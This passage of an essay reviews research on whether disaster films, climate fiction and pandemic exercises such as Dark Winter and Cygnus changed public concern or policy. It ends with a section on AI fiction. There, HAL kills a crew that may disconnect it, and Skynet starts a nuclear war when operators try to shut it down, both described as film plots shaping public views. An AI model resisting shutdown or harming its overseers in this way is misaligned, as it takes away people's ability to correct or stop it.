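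In a 2008 meta-analysis of 182 results on collective action, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears found that a belief that the group could succeed, a sense of injustice and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect. Disaster fiction often neglects injustice. The sociologist William Gamson argued in *Talking Politics* (1992) that the anger behind movements needs human culprits, because people respond to bad luck with resignation. *The China Syndrome*, unlike *The Day After*, had a clear culprit, which may be one reason its story was so easy to apply to a real utility.

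Even people who share a movement's beliefs and anger mostly stay at home. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a Dutch community around the time of a march against cruise missiles in The Hague on 29 October 1983, three weeks before ABC's broadcast. Of every 100 residents, about 74 sympathized with the march, 59 had been reached by a recruitment attempt, 10 intended to go, and 4 went. The march was still a success for its organizers, who estimated that 550,000 people took part, nearly 4 percent of the Dutch population.

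If a film had won over half of the 26 residents who did not sympathize, and they had then behaved like the existing sympathizers, it would have added less than one marcher per 100 residents. It could have done more by strengthening the resolve of people who already sympathized, since most sympathizers who did not march dropped out between hearing about the march and deciding to go.

Friends and organizations seem to matter a good deal in whether people who support a cause act on it. In 1964 about a thousand American students applied to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, despite the threat of violence. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applications of those who went with those of about 240 who withdrew. The two groups had similar attitudes, including strong support for civil rights, but those who went belonged to more organizations and had closer ties to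 other volunteers. A television film reaches people at home, usually with their families, and whether anyone then invites them to a meeting depends on whether an organization has a member nearby.

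## Climate films and how long their effects last

Researchers who studied climate films often went back to the same viewers weeks later, unlike most experimenters who study stories, and one economist tracked purchases for two years. Climate films therefore offer the best evidence on how long effects last, and some of the best on concern and action.

### The Day After Tomorrow

20th Century Fox released *The Day After Tomorrow* in about 80 countries at the end of May 2004. In Roland Emmerich's film, global warming shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic, and a new ice age begins across the northern hemisphere almost at once. An American vice president ignores a scientist's warnings, then tornadoes wreck Los Angeles and a wave floods Manhattan. Climate scientists could not rule out a shutdown of the current, but the sudden freeze was fantasy.

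Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies American opinion on climate change, saw the trailers and arranged national surveys for one week before the film's release, three weeks after and four months after. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, he wanted to test the effect of "vicarious experience" and expected the film to make people think of climate change as abrupt rather than gradual.

In an essay on his study of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83 percent of people who had seen it were concerned about global warming, against 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could stop the Gulf Stream or start an ice age, and more willing to support climate policy. He adjusted for demographic and political differences, which reduces self-selection bias but doesn't account for prior interest in the climate. He also estimates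 that a tenth of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised national concern by only about one point. The essay gives no results from the four-month survey, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasted.

Two European teams surveyed the same viewers before and after the film. One of them, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Sixty-one percent of viewers gave the same answer both times, 26 percent became more concerned and 12 percent became less concerned. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, neither of which the plot involves, so the film seems to have made them more uneasy about the environment in general. But they thought it slightly less likely that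 they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. Forty-four percent promised to do more than they already did, and fewer than 3 percent said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government.

The German results were less encouraging for the filmmakers. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) matched questionnaires from 1,118 people in six cities. Before the film, 42 percent considered climate change very probable, and afterward only 26 percent did. Most of the shift was to "rather probable", though the share who thought it improbable also rose, from 9 to 11 percent. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers had pictured slow warming in distant places and began to doubt the whole idea when the film showed them a sudden ice age in New York. The film did not make them fatalistic, since 82 percent took its main message to be that people should save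 the climate.

About four weeks later, the German team telephoned some of the viewers. Of the 99 who answered the question about climate change all three times, 48 called it very probable before the film, 30 straight after it, and 33 on the telephone, so most of the drop remained. The group was small and had volunteered, and some of its other answers changed erratically. The number who thought climate protection would not cost very much fell from 41 to 29 after the film and then rose to 52, which the film can hardly explain.

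A second British team, led by Andrew Balmford at Cambridge, surveyed some filmgoers before the film and others after it. Those surveyed afterwards were more willing to spend money on cutting emissions but understood the science less well, according to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), which also pointed out that people in such surveys aren't spending real money.

The American and European researchers disagree about whether the film made climate change seem more likely, partly because they asked different questions. The Americans asked whether warming could cause particular disasters, and someone who has just watched the Gulf Stream stop in the film can easily agree that it might. The Europeans asked how probable climate change was, or whether viewers would live to see it, and an implausible plot could lower both estimates. The audiences also held different beliefs beforehand.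 Nine in ten of the Germans already thought climate change probable, so their answers had more room to fall than to rise.

Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz examined traffic to six climate websites from April to June 2004. Leiserowitz reports that interest was higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Because the increase began before the film opened, trailers and news coverage must have caused some of it. Two of the organizations put up their pages about the film only on the day it opened and missed the first week of extra visitors. The freeze campaign of 1983 had avoided that mistake by preparing months ahead.

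### An Inconvenient Truth and carbon offsets

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary built around Al Gore's slide lecture on climate change. It shows a future of flooded coasts, and researchers have measured what some viewers did after seeing it.

The psychologist Jessica Nolan studied audiences before and after they saw *An Inconvenient Truth*. The film increased their knowledge of what causes global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to cut their own emissions. In a second study, she found that a month after viewing, this willingness had not necessarily led to action.

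*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) uses sales records instead of questionnaires to study whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments toward projects, such as wind farms, that are supposed to cancel out some of the buyer's own emissions. The economist Grant Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets that the nonprofit retailer Carbonfund sold between March 2006 and March 2008, with each buyer's zip code, and a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played. He compared changes in sales within 10 miles of those places with changes farther away. A difference that appeared just as the film opened and disappeared as it left theaters would be hard to explain by anything else.

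In June and July 2006, sales near the cinemas rose by about 50 percent relative to sales elsewhere. The increase was larger within five miles than between five and ten, as expected if the film caused it. The effect was weaker in August and September and close to zero by October. Sales did not then fall below normal, so the film had not merely led people to buy offsets earlier than they would have anyway. A Carbonfund offset typically covers one year, so buyers who remained convinced would have had reason to buy another in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no increase that summer. Carbonfund did not remind customers when their year was up, and he wonders whether a reminder would have helped.

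The absolute increase was tiny. Carbonfund sold about 182 more offsets than it otherwise would have, for $16,150. If every other retailer gained in proportion, the film led to about 7,280 extra sales nationally. It took about $22.5 million in cinemas in those four months, or about 3.5 million tickets at $6.50 each, which works out to about one extra offset for every 500 tickets. These extra offsets covered roughly a year's emissions from 5,500 American households.

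Jacobsen argues that the film could have had a larger effect through public opinion. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 percent in June 2006 to 50 percent in July, while the film was in theaters. But that July was also one of the hottest on record in the United States, which may explain part of the rise. By October 2009, after the financial crisis, the share had fallen to 36 percent.

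### The Age of Stupid and its audience

In *The Age of Stupid* (2009), an old man living alone in the ruined world of 2055 looks through real footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves. Its makers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) noted that none of the five studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* she reviewed had checked whether viewers took any action, and she designed her survey to find out.

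She questioned 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. The audience was not typical, since about 78 percent gave interest in or concern about climate change as a reason for coming, and 36 percent were already active in a group that campaigned on it. Among viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*, 36 percent in the German cities and 5 percent in Norwich came because of the subject.

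Because so many viewers were already committed, concern could hardly rise. The share who were very concerned was 82 percent before the film, 83 percent after it and 82 percent at the follow-up. Yet when Howell asked directly whether the film had increased their concern, 83 percent said it had. Some were probably more worried than the scale could measure, and some may have answered generously because they agreed with the film.

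Viewers' motivation and sense that they could do something rose significantly, but neither gain lasted to the follow-up. The film prompted some people to cut their emissions, making it one of the few cases with evidence of action, perhaps partly because staff at many early screenings handed out packs with a short list of suggestions. Even so, 15 percent of viewers came out more confused about what they could do.

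### Short stories, tornado films and a comet

In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and five colleagues, including Leiserowitz, randomly assigned Americans to read a short story about climate change or one on another subject. One of the climate stories, by Paolo Bacigalupi, follows a man who is paid to rip out thirsty trees in a drought-stricken Southwest. Right after reading, people who had read a climate story held slightly stronger beliefs about global warming than the others. A month later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

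Viewers seem less likely to connect a film with climate change when its story deals less with the subject. Griffin (2017), in *Audience Reactions to Climate Change and Science in Disaster Cli-fi Films*, showed six small groups of American students one of three low-budget films, such as *NYC: Tornado Terror*, in which characters briefly blame global warming for the destruction. Asked what they remembered, students tended to mention scenes such as a ball of lightning killing an office worker. Many accepted that climate change makes weather more extreme but thought the films did not show how. One said that global warming was "just something to blame for this". Climate skeptics found a climate message in the films most readily, and one called it propaganda.

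Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* (2021) is an extreme case of this indirectness. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the earth, and politicians and television hosts treat it as a nuisance. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change, but viewers who had missed his interviews could as easily apply the story to COVID-19. Netflix reported 152 million hours of viewing in a single week, then a record for one of its films and equal to about 66 million complete viewings. The film drew impressive attention, but its effects on behavior are harder to study. Netflix released it to all subscribers at once, so researchers have no comparison group like Jacobsen's distant towns.

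More recently, researchers have tried having a scientist discuss the films with the audience. *The communication format, Science & Cinema*, by Walter, Treiber and colleagues, describes two evenings on which a climate researcher discussed clips from *The Day After Tomorrow*, *Snowpiercer* and other films, corrected their errors and ended with hopeful examples of what policy could do. Of the 95 people who filled in questionnaires, many said they had learned something. Average concern about climate change did not rise, however. It was 5.81 out of 7 before the event and 5.54 after it. As in Edinburgh, people who already cared about climate change had bought most of the tickets.

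### The results by weeks elapsed

| Work and place | Measure | At or near the time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, US websites | Attention | Traffic up from 10 days before release | Back to normal after about 3 weeks |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, US surveys | Concern | | 3 weeks: 83% of viewers, 72% of others |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Norwich | Concern | 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | 4 weeks: most urgency gone, in groups totaling 11 people |
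| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany | Belief that climate change is very probable | 48 of 99 people, then 30 | 4 weeks: 33 of 99 |
| Climate short stories, US | Beliefs and attitudes | Small gain | 4 weeks: no detectable gain |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*, Nolan's viewers | Willingness, then action | Willingness up | 4 weeks: action did not reliably follow |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*, US offset sales | Action | Up 50% in weeks 1 to 8 | About 17 weeks: close to zero. One year: no repeat |
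| *The Age of Stupid*, Edinburgh | Concern | 82% very concerned, then 83% | 10 to 14 weeks: 82% |
| *The Age of Stupid*, Edinburgh | Motivation and sense of agency | Up | 10 to 14 weeks: gains gone |

The gains that researchers followed up had mostly disappeared within one to four months. The loss of belief in Germany persisted more, at least for a month. This fits the suspicion that an implausible film leaves doubts that outlast the excitement, though 99 people are too few to be sure.

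### Why the effects fade

Weak stories may well explain why *The Day After Tomorrow* had such a mixed effect on the night people saw it, but they don't explain why the effects faded. A Norwich viewer complained that you "didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and several others thought they would have trusted a BBC film more. But most people took *An Inconvenient Truth* seriously as science, and it still lost its effect on sales within four months, while the short stories' effects faded within one month.

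Another explanation is that the films gave viewers nothing specific to do. In the Norwich focus groups, one person had wanted to act but "didn't quite know what I could do", and another said that the film should have ended with instructions. *An Inconvenient Truth* did suggest actions in its closing credits, such as changing a light bulb and checking tire pressure. Nobody has shown one cinema audience a climate film with a specific request and a similar audience the same film without it, then followed up with both a few months later. The idea has some support from Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found no fading in health experiments, where the request was usually clear. A request might also make an effect last by prompting a permanent change, such as insulating a house, which saves energy long after the viewer has forgotten the film.

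Messages that only frighten people may be better at getting them to talk than to act. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team reported testing 11 short climate interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased sharing on social media the most. None of the 11 increased the amount of tedious work people would do to have trees planted, and several reduced it.

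Perhaps the audiences were already too concerned for the films to have a lasting effect, which fits the Edinburgh study. But Jacobsen's estimate was, if anything, slightly larger in conservative areas, although the difference could be chance. The effect also disappeared among the short-story readers, who had not chosen what they read.

Ordinary forgetting is the explanation that fits the most cases. Several of the eleven people in Norwich, admittedly a small sample, described it in much the same way. One expected his concern to fade "until the next thing triggers it to the forefront". Another recalled that after the zombie film *28 Days Later* he spent about a month wondering how he would protect his family from zombies. The pattern also appears outside films. When political scientists randomly varied the timing of television advertisements for the governor of Texas in 2006, the advertisements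 moved voters substantially, but most of the effect was gone within a week or so.

Some of the apparent decline may come from inflated early results. Viewers who answered the same questions twice in one evening may have tried to please the researchers, which would raise the figures collected in the foyer but not the later ones. That can't explain why enthusiasm also faded among people who bought carbon offsets, since they did not know that anyone would study them. On balance, weak stories, a lack of requests to viewers, and audiences that were already concerned seem to explain why the first effect was small, and forgetting explains most of the later decline.

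### Real weather

Concern also fades after real storms and heat waves. Lowe and colleagues concluded from earlier research that experiencing extreme weather, like seeing a major film, raises interest in climate change only temporarily. Later studies with much larger samples mostly support this. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) matched American polls to local temperatures and found that for each 3.1 degrees Fahrenheit the previous week was above normal, people were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. David Konisky and two colleagues (2016) combined several years of a large election survey with federal records of floods, droughts, heat and hurricanes. Recent extreme weather near a person's home was associated with modestly greater concern about climate change, but weather further in the past was not.

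A film and a spell of bad weather seem to affect concern to a fairly similar degree, although their effects are hard to put on one scale. The comparison favors the films a little, because much of the weather in these records was unpleasant rather than disastrous. One Norwich participant better illustrated what a personal disaster can do. He said he used to drive fast until he had a very bad crash, and had driven more sensibly ever since.

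Living near a disaster can also change votes. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found that Californian neighborhoods within about three miles of a recent wildfire gave environmental ballot measures 5 to 6 points more support than those more than nine miles away, though mainly in Democratic areas. No study of a climate film has found an effect of that size on how people voted. But Emmerich's film reached many more people than lived near those fires, with an audience of 70 to 100 million by mid-September 2004.

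Neither films nor disasters have reliably produced climate laws. In October 2003 the US Senate rejected a cap on greenhouse gas emissions by 55 votes to 43. In June 2005, a year after *The Day After Tomorrow* was released, it rejected a revised version by 60 to 38, partly because the sponsors had added support for nuclear power. Two months later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Many commentators connected the storm with global warming, but Congress did not cap emissions. In response to the storm, it passed a law in October 2006 that reorganized FEMA.

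## Pandemic thrillers and exercises before COVID-19

From 2001 to 2019, officials in Washington and London rehearsed their responses to a series of imaginary epidemics. The organizers recorded what was missing each time, so COVID-19 makes it possible to check which gaps had been filled. Governments had bought smallpox vaccine but had done little about masks, testing, spare staff or who would be in charge.

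### Dark Winter

Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise, in which the players talk through an invented crisis. According to Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse*, John Hamre, who conceived it, was the defense official President Clinton had asked whether *The Cobra Event* was plausible. By 2001 Hamre was running the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which held the exercise at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June with biodefense specialists from Johns Hopkins University and two other organizations.

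Twelve current and former officials played the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. In the scenario, terrorists infect 3,000 people by releasing smallpox in shopping malls in three cities. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. After 13 days it has 16,000 cases, 1,000 deaths and no vaccine left, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Health experts in the game warned that the worst case was 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. When the federal players discussed quarantines, Keating told them that governors would not let their states be turned into "leper colonies."

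The players could not have won. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that the designers reviewed 34 European smallpox outbreaks and used the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a growing crisis. According to Drexler's *Secret Agents* (2002), the real outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35 before Yugoslavia vaccinated 20 million people and stopped it within nine weeks. The outcomes differed mostly because of the vaccine supply, as the designers meant to show. But the anthropologist Ron Barrett objects that the designers ignored another cause of the real outbreak's severity, the poor public health services available to Kosovo's marginalized Albanians.

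The players at Andrews had made the decisions themselves, whereas a film's audience can blame the writer for a disaster. Several players later testified to Congress. After watching a video of the exercise, one committee chairman asked his staff how the country had finally controlled the outbreak, and they told him that it hadn't.

### The vaccine and the anthrax letters

Tara O'Toole, who helped design Dark Winter, and her colleagues briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on the exercise in September 2001, and "new vaccine was ordered within the week", according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that O'Toole later joined. The official dates in *Acambis/Baxter will produce 155 million doses by end of 2002* (2001), a press release from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), suggest that the exercise played a smaller role than this account implies, but if it did cause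 the order, it was one of the most effective substitutes for a real disaster on record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The government orders 40 million doses from the drugmaker Acambis, for delivery by 2004 |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter |
| September 2001 | The attacks of September 11. Acambis agrees to deliver 54 million doses by late 2002 |
| October 2001 | The first death from the anthrax letters |
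| 28 November 2001 | The government orders another 155 million doses for $428 million |

The order made "within the week" apparently enlarged and sped up a contract signed nine months before the exercise. The big purchase came in November, and HealthDay's *U.S. Boosts Production of Smallpox Vaccine* (2001) attributed its urgency to the hijackings and the anthrax letters.

Neither attack involved smallpox, and smallpox vaccine does not protect against anthrax. The attacks can explain why Washington suddenly spent money on biodefense, but not why so much of it went to this vaccine. Dark Winter is one possible reason. Another is that, as Lakoff reports, biodefense experts had agreed at a 1999 meeting that smallpox was the main biological threat. One of them was D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox and founded the Hopkins center that helped design the exercise. In the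 fall of 2001 he took charge of the health department's new preparedness office. In Kingdon's terms, the real attacks opened the policy window, and the exercise's organizers had a proposal ready and soon had a colleague in government.

Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to several billion the next year. Acambis eventually delivered 182.5 million doses of smallpox vaccine, according to FDAnews' *U.S. CDC to Order 10 Million More Doses of Smallpox Vaccine*. Persuading people to take it was harder. Nunn had told Congress that emergency workers needed vaccinating before any attack, and in December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate up to half a million health workers, but fewer than 40,000 agreed. The government could buy vaccine by signing a contract, but fixing most of the other problems Dark Winter exposed, such as the lack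 of spare hospital capacity, required thousands of institutions to change.

### Contagion

Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011) is the most scientifically careful of the pandemic thrillers. An American executive brings a new virus home from Hong Kong and dies within days. Government scientists trace her contacts and work on a vaccine while a blogger sells a fake cure. The virus kills 26 million people. The screenwriter, Scott Z. Burns, consulted Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who had worked with Henderson on smallpox. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, modeled the film's virus on Nipah, a bat virus that can reach people through pigs.

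The filmmakers hoped to win support for public health. One of the producers was Participant, the company behind *An Inconvenient Truth*. When the film opened, Lipkin argued in the *New York Times* that the threat it depicted was real and that the country's public health system lacked the money to meet it. The film earned about $136 million worldwide, but federal grants for state health departments' emergency preparedness, which had been shrinking since the mid-2000s, did not recover.

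Much of the interest in *Contagion* came after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. Warner Bros. said the film ranked 270th among the studio's older titles at the end of 2019 and second by March 2020, behind only the Harry Potter films. Some psychologists thought such stories might serve as practice. Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people in April 2020 and found that fans of zombie and apocalypse films said they felt better prepared for the pandemic, though people who were already cautious may be more likely to enjoy those films.

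### Five more rehearsals

| Exercise | Players | Scenario | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, February 2016 | English health agencies, with Welsh and Scottish observers | MERS, a deadly coronavirus, reaches England and infects 50 people | Protective equipment, beds, testing that could expand, a quarantine plan |
| Cygnus, 18–20 October 2016 | More than 950 people from government, health services and prisons across Britain | Influenza infects up to half the population and kills 200,000 to 400,000 | Care homes, spare staff, no overview of the plans |
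| Clade X, 15 May 2018 | Former senators and health officials, and one serving member of Congress | A group releases an engineered virus that kills 150 million worldwide | Slow vaccine development, weak hospitals and health departments |
| Crimson Contagion, January–August 2019 | 19 federal agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals | Influenza arrives from China and kills 586,000 Americans | Money, supplies, confusion over who was in charge |
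| Event 201, 18 October 2019 | 15 leaders from business, government and public health | A coronavirus spreads from Brazilian pig farms and kills 65 million | Cooperation between governments and companies on supplies, trade and public information |

Public Health England's report on Cygnus, *Annex B* (2020), concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organizations that no longer existed, and some agencies relied on staff memories of the mild 2009 influenza pandemic. Local officials doubted that care homes could take the patients hospitals planned to send them. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many of them untested.

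Tom Daschle, whose Senate office had received an anthrax letter in 2001, played in Clade X, an exercise run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A week before it, the head of the White House's pandemic office left and the administration merged his team into others. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), the center repeated the exercise the following January with players including three members of Congress and two senior administration officials.

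Crimson Contagion was the government's own exercise, led by the health department. During the exercise, state officials did not know which federal agency to ask for equipment, and agencies disagreed about who was leading the response. According to the draft report, dated October 2019, American factories could not make enough protective equipment. The public learned of the report only when the *New York Times* published it in March 2020.

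Event 201 most closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held it in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation and streamed it live. The hosts issued seven recommendations on 17 January 2020, six days before China locked down Wuhan.

### What was missing in 2020

The United States had used about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and had not replaced most of them. In March 2020 officials estimated that the stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks a severe pandemic would need. Governors bid against one another and against the federal government for masks and ventilators, a conflict much like the one Keating acted out in 2001.

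*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives a fuller account for Britain. It is the first report of the public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge, who found that the country had no system of testing and contact tracing that it could expand. Public Health England, the agency responsible, had planned for outbreaks of a few hundred cases, and the government had to build mass testing from scratch. The National Health Service was already running at full capacity every winter. In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

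### Why the warnings failed

The warnings had reached senior ministers. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, chaired one of the emergency meetings in Exercise Cygnus, and the prime minister discussed pandemic influenza with ministers four months later. But ministers have to fund preparations immediately and may never see the benefit. If a severe pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, a minister who stays in office for two years has about a 4 percent chance of needing stockpiled masks, but is certain to face questions about their cost.

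Nobody was responsible for carrying out many of the recommendations. Alice produced 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. Two of them, a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled MERS and a comparison of quarantine with isolation at home, were not completed. The government set up a board to oversee the work from Cygnus, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The ministerial committee that had requested the board never met again.

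The scenarios also directed attention to the wrong measures. Dark Winter and Clade X simulated attacks, which put the focus on vaccine stockpiles and security agencies. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion simulated influenza, and Cygnus began in the seventh week of the outbreak, too late for the players to try to stop it early. Hallett found that no British exercise had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Alice involved a coronavirus and its participants discussed quarantine at length, so a better choice of virus would not have been enough. According to Hallett, no one in the health department or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

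Many of the officials in charge changed between the exercises and the pandemic. In January 2017 President Obama's departing team led Donald Trump's incoming officials through a pandemic scenario, but by March 2020 about two-thirds of the Trump officials who attended had left the government. Matt Hancock, who became British health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had found it reassuring to learn that a board was handling the lessons of Cygnus.

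Secrecy may have mattered as much as any of this, because voters could not ask what the government was doing about findings they had never seen. The public did not see the Cygnus report until *The Guardian* obtained it in May 2020. Private care home providers had no chance to learn from it, and the association of local councils did not hear of Alice until 2022. Event 201 was public, but its hosts were a university center, a foundation and a business forum, which had no authority over governments.

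### Where exercises helped

Some of the work was finished. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* reports that Cygnus led ministers to draft emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of medicines. Hallett acknowledged those gains but pointed out that the same planning had stopped much of the pandemic work.

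U.S. biodefense spending after 2001 led to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which Congress created in 2006 to help companies develop drugs and vaccines against biological threats. In 2020 the authority financed much of the work on COVID-19 vaccines. The anthrax letters probably contributed more to its creation than Dark Winter did.

The best evidence that exercises help comes from South Korea. On 17 December 2019 its disease control agency rehearsed its response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. The specialists worked out how to identify the virus and test for it, and they used those methods when the first real patient arrived a month later. But South Korea had already had a real outbreak of MERS in 2015, which killed 38 people and put about 17,000 into quarantine. Afterward it built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories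 that could expand testing quickly.

This allows a rough comparison between a real disaster and a staged one, because Britain rehearsed an outbreak of the same disease the following year. The real outbreak led to laboratories and new hospital rooms, while the rehearsal led to 12 actions that nobody was responsible for. The two countries differ in many other ways, but SARS provides a similar comparison. Taiwan, which suffered badly from SARS in 2003, also expanded testing quickly in 2020. Britain, which had one confirmed case of SARS and held an exercise about it, did not.

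Hallett still thinks exercises are worth holding. She recommended a national exercise at least every three years, followed by a public report within three months and an action plan within six months that assigns each step to an organization. The UK Government (2025) published an update on these recommendations in June 2025, and that autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal.

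### Hancock's film and the Event 201 rumors

In February 2021 Hancock told the radio station LBC that *Contagion* had influenced how he bought vaccines. In the film, the worst conflict comes after scientists develop a vaccine, when people fight over who gets it first and officials allocate doses by a lottery of birthdays. Hancock said this was one reason he had insisted on 100 million doses of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine when others would have settled for 30 million. He added that the film was not his main source of advice.

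He was describing his own success, and a specialist task force did much of the buying, so it is uncertain how much the film contributed. His account is plausible, though, because the lesson he took from the film was specific and matched a decision he had the power to make. Hearing about Cygnus, by contrast, had reassured him.

By late January 2020, people were claiming online that the hosts of the Event 201 exercise had predicted the pandemic or planned it. On 24 January the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that it had made no prediction. Its web page *Event 201* carries a notice that the scenario and the figures in its model were fictional, as does its page on Dark Winter. The rumors continued, and that August a sequel to the conspiracy video *Plandemic* made Event 201 its main subject. In a bestselling 2021 book, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. devoted a chapter, "Germ Games", to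 the exercises, which he treated as rehearsals for authoritarian rule. Four years later he became the US health secretary, in charge of the department that had run Crimson Contagion.

The realism that makes an exercise useful before a disaster makes it look suspicious afterward. The makers of *The China Syndrome* had no connection with the people running the reactor at Three Mile Island, and nobody accused them of damaging it. The players in Event 201, however, included the kind of officials and executives who later managed the pandemic.

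### COVID-19 as a focusing event

COVID-19 has killed more than a million Americans, about the number in Dark Winter's worst case. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022 but did not provide the $88 billion over five years that President Biden had requested to prepare for the next pandemic. More than half the states passed laws limiting what health officials could order in an emergency. The pandemic drew enormous attention to preparedness but produced little agreement on what to do, and it made some of the measures planners had recommended less popular. If a million real deaths had this result, a more frightening exercise would probably not have done much better.

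*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 paper, argues that the pandemic also weakened the effect of later disasters on the public. The researchers used Google searches to measure a year of public interest in each of 18 hurricanes, six before COVID-19, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic. They blame the flood of information and misinformation, and political polarization, for making people less responsive to events and to the stories advocates tell about them.

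The number of hurricanes is small, and the storms differ greatly in damage and in how many people lie in their path. People may also have moved their searches to social media. But if the researchers are right about the cause, new disaster fiction has a more tired audience than *Contagion* had in 2011.

In Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War: A Scenario*, an explosion at a Russian laboratory releases an engineered form of plague. Travelers carry it to a Frankfurt disco, a cruise ship and Skid Row in Los Angeles, where officials at first suspect a bad batch of drugs. The United States imposes martial law, and a hasty Russian antidote causes infertility and birth defects. Jacobsen alternates the story with real accidents and war games, including a 2019 explosion that released nothing from the same laboratory. Liptak hopes the book will reach policymakers as *The Cobra Event* did and achieve more.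 Some of the gaps it describes would be cheap to close, such as the exclusion of homeless people from disease surveillance.

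## AI fiction, scenarios and documentaries

The designers of pandemic exercises could base their scenarios on smallpox, influenza and MERS. Writers had no real case of a machine turning on its makers, but they had been telling that story for half a century before most people first used a chatbot. Their listeners already had a picture of the disaster in mind when researchers began to warn the public about advanced AI.

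### What HAL and Skynet left behind

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. The term "artificial intelligence" was then only about a dozen years old, and Michigan Public (2023) credits HAL with making an impression on the public that scientists had not made. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, an American military network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won, and they farm humans for energy.

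Fictional warnings about AI have reached a large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films. In the paper's own survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, conducted in July 2019, 40 percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, almost as many as the 42 percent who named television news. Some mentioned Skynet or the Terminator unprompted. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) judged that the film had influenced people's view of AI "for better or for worse", and there are arguments for both.

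The films gave people a shared picture of the danger. Hungarian researchers interviewed 30 university students in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025, and report the results in Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (2026). The students described robot uprisings and machine dictatorships easily and in detail, and even those who had not seen the films knew the plots from memes and conversation. Most did not expect the films to come true, but used them to think about what might go wrong. When asked about good futures, they gave short, vague answers, mostly describing a more convenient version of the present.

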